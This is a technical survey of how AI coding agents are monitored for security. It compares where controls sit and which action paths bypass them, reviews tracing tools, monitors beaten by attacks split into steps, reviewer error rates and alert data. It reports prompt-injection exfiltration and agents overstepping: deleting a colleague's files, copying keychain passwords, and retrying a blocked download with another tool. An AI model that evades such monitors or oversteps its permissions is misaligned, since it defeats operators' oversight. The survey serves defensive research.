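A plain HTTP gateway checks one path unconditionally, harness permissions check five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. The kernel cannot observe a tool that only changes the harness's memory, and it observes a scheduled job only if the job's eventual execution crosses one of the control's hooks. (A hook is a point in the kernel where a control can attach its own code.)

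"Checked" is a weak standard for subprocesses. If a harness approves a shell command before it starts, guardscope counts everything the command does during the tool call as checked. The theft of the cloud keys by `setup.sh` in the earlier example would count as checked, although it never appeared in a tool call. Only a process that keeps running after the tool call returns is counted in the separate row for background processes.

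Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel: the harness's own file and network operations, local relays, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the lower placements adds detail to the record but no coverage. This holds for these five paths but is too strong as a general rule. For example, a gateway with blocked outbound traffic stops direct connections, which harness permissions neither check nor stop. The derived table also lists two paths that a gateway alone may check but that bypass a gateway combined with permission checks, though it is hard to see how adding those checks could remove coverage.

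The row for the harness's own operations is also debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give the example of the tools Claude Code uses to read and edit files, but an operator's own check on Claude Code's tool calls would seem to cover a file edit at least as well as a shell command. For a harness like that, fewer than five paths may be out of reach below the kernel.

### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's record

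A control's own log is poor evidence of its coverage, because the log gives no sign of actions that never reached the control. Making the log tamper-proof does not help. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a harness's log of its own activity. The log was protected by a hash chain, which reveals later edits, but the chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters injected. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

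guardscope therefore compares each control's log with the record of Tracee, an eBPF sensor that watches the whole machine. Before a test begins, the program sends one action that the control's policy must refuse. The test goes ahead only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal, since a control that had not finished starting up would otherwise look like one with no coverage. The program then replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.

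Afterwards, guardscope matches the two records. If Tracee recorded an action and the control recorded no decision about it, the action bypassed the control. If the control recorded a refusal, guardscope accepts it only when Tracee recorded no sign of the action taking effect.

The matching is easier in a test than in a real investigation. Tool calls carry identifiers that the control copies into its log. Actions outside the tool protocol have no such identifier, so guardscope matches them by their targets, which the test fixes in advance. A defender investigating a real intrusion has no advance list of the files and addresses the agent would target.

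### What the test runs found

Seven of the 15 actions in the workload are calls to tool servers, over HTTP or stdio. The other eight are file writes, process launches, direct network traffic and credential access. Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with the Pi harness. They used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway, Pi's own mechanisms for the placements inside the harness, and the research system ActPlane in the kernel.

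The results below the kernel matched the derived table. The HTTP gateway logged only decisions on HTTP tool calls. Tracee confirmed that blocking outbound traffic also prevented the two direct network actions. Permission checks and a gateway together covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check.

ActPlane had nearly the opposite result. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it launched. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that its hooks do not fully cover. A monitor in the kernel could in principle check tool calls too, so missing them is a limit of ActPlane's hooks. Nobody ran the two kinds of control together, but adding up their results suggests that they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, all except the UDP message.

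These counts come from a workload that uses only four of the 15 paths (HTTP calls, stdio calls, direct connections, and the harness's own operations), so the rest of the derived table is still untested, including every entry marked "depends". The table lists harness permissions as checking subprocesses, but the processes launched in this test bypassed Pi's permission checks, probably because the workload started them directly from the harness instead of through a tool call. ActPlane loaded on only one of the Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. The HTTP gateway gave identical counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests that its counts depend more on the gateway's position than on the harness behind it.

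guardscope measures whether a control checks an action, not whether it recognizes a harmful one, so a checked action may be one that the control wrongly allowed. No model runs during the test, so there is no reasoning to read, and the results cannot show what a chain-of-thought monitor would have added.

### What ActPlane covers in its designers' tests

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces the kind of rule that software projects write for their agents, such as "run the tests before committing". An agent translates the rule into a short formal language, and ActPlane applies it in the Linux kernel by attaching labels to processes, files and network addresses. A process that reads a file of secrets gets the file's label and passes it on to any process it starts and any file it writes. A rule can then forbid anything with that label from connecting to an outside address, however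 many scripts run between the read and the connection.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 sequences of actions that an agent wrote based on 38 rules from real projects. Of these sequences, 114 broke a rule. In a third of the violations, the agent performed the forbidden operation through a direct tool call. In another third, a script performed it, and in the rest, a harmless-looking command ran it from an auxiliary file. ActPlane detected 77 percent of the violations. Three agent-level controls (a language model that reviewed each tool call, pattern matching on tool calls, and a system that tracks data between tools) each detected 34 to 40 percent. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct tool calls but caught almost none of the violations in auxiliary files.

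The agent-level controls failed mainly because they didn't cover enough actions, while ActPlane's misses had more to do with its rules. When a model revised the rules once, after seeing which violations they had missed, detection rose to 95 percent with the same hooks. Most of the missed actions had therefore passed through a hook. The 95 percent figure is too optimistic for new cases because the revision drew on the test's own failures.

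On a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, an agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the remaining 28, the unsafe actions included harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, whose contents ActPlane does not read, and changes inside a service, such as an upload or a database edit. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. It slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9 percent with 32 rules loaded, and the slowdown stayed below 8.4 percent even with 100 rules on the workloads tested.

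This is consistent with guardscope's finding that ActPlane missed every tool call. ActPlane's hooks record when a process starts, so they record a tool call that runs `git commit`. The tool calls in guardscope are instead messages to tool servers, with the request in the message content.

### The trade-off between meaning and breadth

If an agent asks a tool server to read `/data/r.txt`, a gateway's record of the request is much easier to interpret than a kernel sensor's record that some process opened the file. But the gateway records only requests that pass through it, whereas the kernel sensor would record almost any process opening the file, along with thousands of file operations by programs unrelated to the agent.

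*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) found that adding kernel sensors does not show what the recorded actions mean. The paper studies attacks in which planted text makes an agent change its own memory, instructions or configuration. These files are hard to defend because the agent has to update some of them in normal use. In the paper's tests, five Linux sensors running at once recorded all 16 combinations of four operations (write, rename, delete and change permissions) and four kinds of file.

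Chen and colleagues then compared 21 successful attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the records showed which file changed and which agent process changed it. The planted text came from a file in 13 of the attacks, and in 12 of those they could trace a path from reading that file to writing the agent's own file. But they found the same kind of path in all 13 matching clean runs. In the other eight attacks, the text arrived in a user's message or over the network, so the sensors had no file to link it to.

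The host record was nearly complete, but it was not enough to distinguish an attack from routine note-taking. Detectors that relied on it either raised alerts on many legitimate runs or covered only some of the attacks. An agent-level log of the text that preceded each write might distinguish the two, if someone can match the log entry to the write.

### AgentSight: linking by ancestry, timing and content

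Before ActPlane, Zheng worked on that connection in *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that collects both records from outside the harness. One eBPF probe attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the replies after decryption. Another follows every process that descends from the agent and records what it runs, opens and connects to.

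AgentSight then links each response from the model to later system activity using three clues:

- whether the process descends from the agent;
- whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response;
- whether a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the action.

A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the activity makes sense given the task.

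In the main security test, an agent had to download and build a program whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and covered the whole chain from the web page to the upload. The second model rated it an attack with high confidence. In two other cases, AgentSight revealed an agent stuck repeating a failed search and a team of six agents blocking each other's access to files. These demonstrations don't include a count of missed attacks or false alarms. On three programming tasks, AgentSight increased running time by 0.4 to 4.9 percent, with an average of 2.9 percent.

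Even this combined record can be incomplete. AgentSight reads what the harness receives, so if a provider sends its model's reasoning as an encrypted block, as OpenAI does with Codex, AgentSight should be unable to read it. The links can also fail when an action comes late or from an unrelated process. For example, if an agent schedules a job to run an hour later, the system's scheduler starts it, so the new process does not descend from the agent and the delay is far longer than half a second.

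### Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the agent

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles delayed actions by marking files as well as processes. Every process that an agent starts inherits a marker. Every ordinary file that a marked process writes also gets the marker, as does every process that later reads the file. When a marked process ends, its parent also counts as influenced by the agent.

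Cui and colleagues tested a chain in which an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, could not follow the file once it left the application. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two processor types. The experimenters designed the chain to exercise the marking rules, so the result shows that the rules work reliably but does not measure how many real attacks they would follow. The overhead was 0.2 to 3.5 percent.

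Agent-Warden can show that an agent influenced a process but has no access to the prompt or the model's response. It does not follow data through network connections, pipes between programs, shared memory or some newer methods of file access. The marker on a file can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. A parent process inherits the marker even if it never used its child's output, so some recorded links are false.

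*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It reads the model traffic as AgentSight does, but gives each new prompt a numbered label that spreads through processes, files and network connections. An investigator who finds a suspicious process can look up its label and retrieve the exchange with the model that led to it.

Bao and colleagues demonstrated AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a connection to an attacker, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. In the other, an agent planted an instruction in a project file during one session and followed it in a later session, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it could not have made either link, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

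With its extra tracking, AgentLoupe added 4.5 to 8.0 percent to running time on three tasks, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 percent for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe's labels spread too far or fail to spread, so its accuracy is unknown. If labels spread too far, an investigator could attribute much of the machine's activity to one prompt.

### When a link is wrong

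A false link may be worse than a missing one, since it can attribute activity to the wrong agent or tool call. When an agent reports that it is running a command, *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) searches for a matching process within a window of at most three seconds by default. To limit this risk, it records a link only if exactly one process matches, and marks the link as inferred.

The rule works when the right process is among the candidates. If two processes match, ExecWeave leaves the link blank, whereas a tool that always picked the nearest match would sometimes be wrong. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one lookalike, ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike. Gaps in the host record can therefore lead to false records of what the agent did.

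Such gaps are common when a sensor takes periodic snapshots instead of recording each event. ExecWeave's portable sensor uses snapshots so that it can run on several operating systems. It detected 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took one every half second. Many of the small commands that agents run could finish in less than half a second. The sensor also added between 62 and 409 percent to the running time of workloads with many files and processes. Sensors built on eBPF avoid this timing problem because they react to each event, but they still miss events they have no hook for.

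All of these methods work within one machine. When an agent calls a tool server on another machine, the local sensors record the connection, but only the server's own records show what the server does.

### From action paths to attack stages

Toyoda and colleagues do not relate their paths to the stages of an intrusion. The mapping below is inferred from how the paths and ATT&CK's tactics are defined, and no experiment has tested it. It assumes that the defender runs the agent.

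| Stage | Paths that the agent would probably use | Placements that could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Subprocesses | Harness for the launch; kernel |
| Persistence | Scheduled jobs, background processes, changes to startup or memory files | Kernel, but for scheduled jobs only with suitable hooks |
| Credential Access | Files that the harness opens itself, subprocesses | Kernel; harness for the launch of a subprocess |
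| Discovery | Subprocesses, tool-server calls | Harness; kernel; gateway for tool-server calls |
| Lateral Movement | Direct connections, remote-login programs | Kernel; harness for the launch of a program |
| Collection | File operations, tool-server calls | Kernel; harness or gateway for tool-server calls |
| Command and Control | Direct connections, local relays, background processes | Kernel; blocking outbound traffic prevents direct connections |
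| Exfiltration | Direct connections, tool-server calls | Kernel; gateway for tool-server calls; blocking outbound traffic prevents direct connections |

On this reading, controls below the kernel are weakest at Persistence and Command and Control, since both stages rely on activity that continues after a tool call ends. They do better at Discovery, where the agent needs the results back. Credential Access is the only stage in the table that shares its name with a class of actions in guardscope's workload. Those actions bypassed every control inside the harness, a worse result than the "partial" predicted in the table. However, they did not start as tool calls, and an agent that opened the same files through a tool call might have been easier to catch.

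A file path also does not identify an attack stage by itself. Chen and colleagues match the file operations in their study to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS, and a single write to an agent's memory file can count as both poisoning the agent's context and manipulating stored data. An agent may delete a file to hide evidence or to cause damage, and the kernel's record would be the same in both cases.

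The table omits Initial Access because guardscope tracks what an agent does, and a hijacking begins with text that the agent reads. The mapping also does not apply to an agent run by an outside attacker, because the victim cannot install any of these controls on the attacker's machine.

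## Controlled tests of whether monitors recognise an attack

guardscope and the tracing tools show which actions reach a monitor, but a monitor that receives an action can still judge it wrongly. To measure recognition, a tester needs actions with known labels, some harmful and some legitimate. The test then gives two error rates: the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses, and the share of legitimate ones that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything misses nothing.

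### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps

A model may refuse to break into a server but agree to separate requests that serve the same attack, such as listing some files, explaining a script and checking whether a password works. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied such split tasks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A sequential monitor evaluates each request together with earlier ones, so it can detect a purpose that isn't apparent from any single request.

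That work kept all the pieces of a task in one conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) spread them across separate agent contexts and user accounts. A supervising model split a hacking exercise into narrow pieces for GPT-5.2 agents, and the monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. The monitor caught essentially every attack at modest false-alarm rates when the pieces ran one after another in a single context, but only about 20 percent when they ran in separate contexts under different accounts. On average, the single-context attacks got only as far as obtaining access before detection, while the distributed ones could complete nearly the whole exploit.

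Reading the whole sequence of requests helps only if the monitor has all of them, so the failure is partly due to missing requests. Brown and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious entries together. To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 attack tasks in ordinary coding and web traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

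| Benign conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Benign conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Related contexts across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One context | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Related contexts across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The gain is moderate, and false alarms remain a problem. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent means about 400 benign conversations are wrongly refused. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks. Only a model's provider can compare accounts in this way, so the method can't catch an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

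Monitors that check one call at a time have the same weakness when they oversee agents doing scientific research. In *SciTrace* (2026), such a monitor approved every tool call in 18 biology tasks and 16 chemistry tasks that GPT-4o judged unsafe as a whole. In one biology task, three requests about a pathogen each passed when checked separately, but a check on the whole sequence stopped the third. These tasks were not cyberattacks, and a model labelled them, so the counts illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it occurs in intrusions.

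### Error rates of the reviewers built into coding agents

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval of tool calls. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tool outputs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first stage flags 8.5 percent of ordinary calls, and a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged calls cuts this to 0.4 percent. The second stage also raises the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 17 percent figure is roughly 9 to 30 percent.

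Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human testers. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is a separate agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the agent's results on synthetic tests but not the sample sizes. Two outside groups have also tested such reviewers, in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

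| Reviewer | Tester | Harmful actions | Missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Vendor | 52 real oversteps | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Claude Code | Vendor | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | As above |
| Claude Code | Vendor | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | Not part of the test |
| Claude Code | Outside group, April 2026 | Oversteps among 160 reviewed actions | 70% | 32% |
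| Claude Code | Outside group, November 2026 | 24 oversteps | 54% | 37% of 52 |
| Codex | Vendor | Synthetic oversteps | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Codex | Vendor | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | As above |
| Codex | Outside group, November 2026 | 84 oversteps | 93% | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code | Outside group, November 2026 | 35 oversteps | 80% | 31% of 49 |

The gap between the vendors' figures and the outside ones comes largely from the choice of tasks. Both outside groups used AmPermBench, 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old files or restarting services, written to leave unclear what the agent is allowed to do. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of tickets, and the agent also deletes a colleague's files. The benchmark counts this as an overstep, but the user never said whose files the agent could delete.

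Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 oversteps broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. They then added a sentence stating the rule and resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from 67 to 8 percent for Claude Code, from 92 to between 20 and 26 percent for Codex, and from 80 to 20 percent for Qwen Code. False blocks fell as well. Switching to a stronger model had not reliably helped. (The stronger Claude model missed fewer oversteps only because it refused to give verdicts, which Claude Code treats as blocks.)

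How much reading more of the record helped also depended on whether the rule was explicit. The average miss rate across ten model settings changed as follows.

| What the reviewer reads | Rule unstated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the owner and status of each target | 59% | 1% |

A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is, so a reviewer given the rule still needs the earlier output listing the owners. Without the rule, the owner's name makes little difference. Anthropic likewise found that adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made its classifier worse at catching oversteps, perhaps because the agent's account of its actions influenced the verdict.

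Most of these results concern agents that stray, and the evidence on hijacked agents is harder to interpret. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average when the same models ran with no reviewer, so the reviewing classifier had almost nothing to catch. A test in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions is more informative about the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

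### Agent records and host records on the same attacks

A fair comparison of agent-level and host-level monitoring requires records from both layers for the same sessions. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected both for 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running in containers. The agent-level record contained the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript, and the host record contained system calls. The attacks included tampered tools, planted instructions and harmful requests from the user.

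Ten detectors scored each session using one record or both. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC values below are averages over the ten detectors for eight of the twelve kinds of attack.

| Attack | Agent-level record | Host record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool quietly copies secrets into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
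| Poisoned audit log (11 sessions) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Injected shell command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Data sent to a redirected address | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Persistence in several steps | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Planted reference in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulated preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Copying secrets into a log never shows up in the transcript, and a planted reference changes text without producing unusual system calls in the host record. For most other attacks, the transcript and the host record contain different clues, and a detector does better with both. On kinds of attack absent from their training data, seven of the ten detectors also did best with both records, and the other three did best with the host record alone.

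These scores come from trained or prompted detectors. The default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source host monitor, scored only 0.57 on the same sessions and system calls. Falco's rules are written for servers, where it is unusual for a shell to start dozens of programs, but coding agents do this routinely. A host sensor with excellent coverage may therefore recognise very little without rules written for agents. King and colleagues also counted a session as malicious only if the collected evidence showed the attack's effect, so the scores measure how well detectors recognise attacks whose effects appear in that evidence. An AUROC also doesn't give the number of false alarms at a given alert threshold.

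A trained detector can also learn patterns specific to one harness. When King and colleagues switched to a different model and harness, one detector's score fell to 0.66. The detector had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code creates in every session but the new harness often does not.

### Honeypots and cyber ranges

When an outsider attacks, the defender has no transcript of the attacking agent, so tests have to count what the agent triggers on the victim's systems. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. It recognises attackers almost perfectly, but only those who make contact with it.

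According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Reworr and Volkov introduced honeypots for AI attackers in late 2024, as did Pasquini and colleagues separately. Their decoys contained planted text that led an attacking agent to reveal itself or sabotage its own attack. This may work less well on newer models, which developers train to resist such text. Some agents can also identify decoys. One correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt listed the signs of a honeypot, and in 19 percent without the list. In *Honeyval* (2026), honeypots run by a language model kept most hacking agents busy for longer than rule-based honeypots did, which gives the defender more evidence about the attacker's methods.

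Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, ran six AI systems against eight cyber ranges, which are practice networks of many machines, with 156 internal hosts. Some ranges had honeypots or antivirus software, and in selected ones a simulated defender reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. The agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warning logs. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, an agent could alter the file and regain access. This suggests that AI attackers are often noisy, but it doesn't give a detection rate.

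*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared the same networks with and without active AI defenders. The AI attacker achieved 41 to 100 percent of its goals without defenders, depending on the scenario, and 0 to 55 percent with them. In one military scenario, the number of compromised hosts fell from 16 to zero. The defenders also hardened the machines, so the drop reflects prevention as well as detection.

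In an enterprise scenario, a small model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but it then failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

False detections can also do harm. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with human operators in 134 episodes, some with simulated employees creating normal traffic. The defender that best limited the attacker's damage also had the highest defence costs, while the humans were best at avoiding false alerts.

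### The chance of catching a chain at least once

An intrusion usually takes several steps, and one alert in time may be enough to stop it. Let cᵢ be the chance that a monitor covers step i, and rᵢ the chance that it recognises the step if it covers it. It then catches step i with probability cᵢrᵢ and misses it with probability 1 − cᵢrᵢ. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all n steps is the product of the individual chances, so

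chance of at least one detection = 1 − ∏(1 − cᵢrᵢ)

Ji and colleagues measured one layer, auto mode. Of the 253 actions in their test, 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allowed without review. Its classifier missed 70.3 percent of the oversteps it reviewed, and auto mode as a whole missed 81.0 percent. These results give c ≈ 0.64 and r ≈ 0.30, so the chance of catching a harmful action is about 0.19. For a chain of five such actions, the formula gives a 65 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.81⁵).

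With a second layer, a step goes undetected only if both layers miss it. Suppose a host sensor covers 90 percent of steps but recognises only 20 percent of those, so it catches 18 percent. The chance that both layers miss a step is 0.81 × 0.82 = 0.66, and the chance of catching at least one step of a five-step chain appears to rise to 87 percent.

False alarms accumulate across calls in the same way. At a rate of 0.4 percent per call, a harmless session of 200 calls has a 55 percent chance of at least one wrongful block.

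### Shared blind spots

The formula is too optimistic if the steps or the layers tend to fail together, and there is evidence of both. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the monitor flagged a larger share of harmful requests as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but the share did not keep rising after that. A cover story that persuades a monitor at one step may well persuade it at the next. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers reviewing commands blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous ones early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

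In the same experiment, commands that got past auto mode's classifier were also unusually likely to get past the human testers. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers blocked six of those 116, but would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. An unstated rule has a similar effect on the three coding agents' reviewers, because a second reviewer reading the same request doesn't know the rule either.

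To see how much this matters, suppose 20 percent of intrusions fall into a blind spot where neither layer recognises anything, while the layers' average detection rates per step stay at 19 and 18 percent.

| Steps in the chain | One layer, independent | Two layers, independent | One layer, with blind spot | Two layers, same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 34% | 19% | 33% |
| 5 | 65% | 87% | 59% | 74% |
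| 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 80% | 80% |

The blind spot is almost invisible in a single step, so a test on individual actions would not reveal it. It limits detection of long chains to 80 percent, and neither more steps nor a second layer with the same blind spot can raise that limit.

A second layer is therefore most useful when it uses different evidence, even if its average score is mediocre. In King and colleagues' data, the host record helps a great deal when a tool copies secrets into a log, but much less when the attack consists of planted text. Anthropic applies the same idea within the agent-level layer. One check scans tool outputs for planted instructions, while the classifier that judges the agent's actions never reads those outputs, so text that fools the agent cannot directly influence the classifier.

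## Alert data and detection rules from organisations that run agents

Unlike the experimenters in a controlled test, a company's security team doesn't know which actions are harmful and has to judge from the alerts its detection rules raise during ordinary work. Many of those rules are older than coding agents. Most of the published data on how well they work on agent activity comes from security vendors, which have products to sell but also have logs from many companies.

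### Building a rule for stolen credential files

Detection engineering means writing and maintaining the rules that turn logs into alerts. An engineer starts with a hypothesis about what an attacker would do, finds a data source that would record it, and writes the rule's logic. The engineer then tests the rule, tunes it to reduce false alarms, and writes a plan for whoever receives the alert. The template *Alerting and Detection Strategy Framework* also has sections for the rule's blind spots and for the background a responder needs to judge an alert without being an expert.

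The security company Elastic publishes its rules, so anyone can follow one through these steps. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is close to what a team might write after the theft of cloud keys in the build example. Its hypothesis is that attackers use AI agents to find and steal passwords and keys. The data source is the record of file events from Elastic's host sensor. An event matches if it meets three conditions:

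- a process successfully opened, created or changed a file;
- the process has the name of one of about 20 AI tools, such as `claude`, `codex` or `cursor`;
- the file has the name of a known credential store, or of a shell startup file such as `.zshrc`, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

A match raises an alert of high severity.

To test a rule, an engineer carries out the harmful action on purpose and checks for an alert. This rule would fail a test based on the build example, because the process that read Maria's key file was `curl`, which a script had started, and `curl` is not on the rule's list of AI tools. Her machine also appears to run Linux, where Elastic's sensor supplies this rule with events for new files but not for reads. A smaller gap is that the rule's description mentions private SSH keys, whose names usually begin with `id_`, but its list of file names does not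 include those names.

Another Elastic rule covers child processes by collecting the identifiers of all running AI tools and searching for them in the ancestry of any process that has triggered an alert from Elastic's host sensor. It could link `curl` to the agent only if another rule had already flagged `curl` as suspicious.

Elastic has tuned the rule by widening an exception. In version 4, it added an exception for when Claude's desktop app opens its own `Local State` file, a settings file that browsers and similar programs keep. By September 2026, the exception covered `Local State` files throughout the Windows folders where desktop apps keep their data, whichever AI tool opened them. This should remove many false alarms, but an agent that reads another program's `Local State` file in those folders no longer triggers the rule. In Feffer's terms, the exception makes the rule more precise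 but less robust.

Under Elastic's response guide, the analyst checks whether the company has approved the AI tool, whether the tool opened several credential stores in a row, and whether network traffic shows data leaving the machine. The host sensor's file events show which files the tool opened, but they can't answer the other two questions. The company then replaces any keys that the tool may have exposed.

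### Why ordinary agent work triggers it

When a developer asks an agent to deploy a website, the agent may open the file of cloud keys. An agent that installs a program may add a line to `.zshrc` so that the terminal can find the program. As written, the rule matches both actions. It also matches any file named `credentials`, including a dummy file in a project's test folder.

The same conflict appears in Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, which examines a week of data from Windows machines in June 2026. Some of Sophos' endpoint protection rules block an action, while others silently record it. Among blocking rules triggered by AI agents, counted by the number of machines affected, credential access made up 56.2 percent and execution 28.8 percent. Among silent rules, evasion made up 38.5 percent and command and control 34.0 percent. These figures show which kinds of existing rules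 agents trigger, but they don't give a false-alarm rate because Sophos did not count the agent activity that triggered nothing.

The largest group of credential alerts came from a rule against programs that decrypt passwords and cookies stored in a browser. In one case, Claude Code used a browser automation add-on that ran a PowerShell command to decrypt the data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the alert was justified.

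In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site with `certutil`, a Windows tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked several attempts. About ten minutes after the first, Codex switched to `bitsadmin`, another tool that intruders misuse, and Sophos blocked that too. Trying another method after a block used to be a sign of a human intruder, but coding agents now do it routinely.

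Agents have made the assumptions behind some rules less reliable. Elastic's rule *First Time Python Accessed Sensitive Credential Files* classes that first access as highly suspicious, on the assumption that legitimate Python programs rarely open these files. In Sophos's data, several of the credential alerts involved Python processes that agents had started.

On the predicted map, host sensors cover Credential Access well. Sophos's data suggests that they do record these actions, and that the difficulty is in recognising them.

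### Intezer's count of 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), a report by the security company Intezer, gives the largest published count of AI-related alerts. Of about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, some 73,000, or 0.43 percent, were related to AI. Their monthly number rose nearly eightfold (685 percent) between February and June 2026. The report's conclusion gives an 18-fold rise over six months, probably because it includes earlier months when reporting was less complete. Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three classes.

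| Class | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that triggered a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A real exposure, but no compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | 15 |

The real attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. Fishbein found no compromise caused by a company's own agent, so this data contains no confirmed case of a hijacked agent.

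The risks mostly involved agents that developers had started with permission prompts switched off. One agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file in order to read a single token. An AI code editor opened a tunnel from a developer's machine to the public internet. An attacker could have exploited the copied passwords or the tunnel, although nobody had attacked either machine.

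For the noisiest rules, 77 to 99 percent of the AI-related alerts were harmless. Severity labels helped little. At one customer, 55 percent of the alerts that Intezer's system had rated critical came from a single rule about a Windows program for unpacking files, which a coding agent triggered while setting up its working environment.

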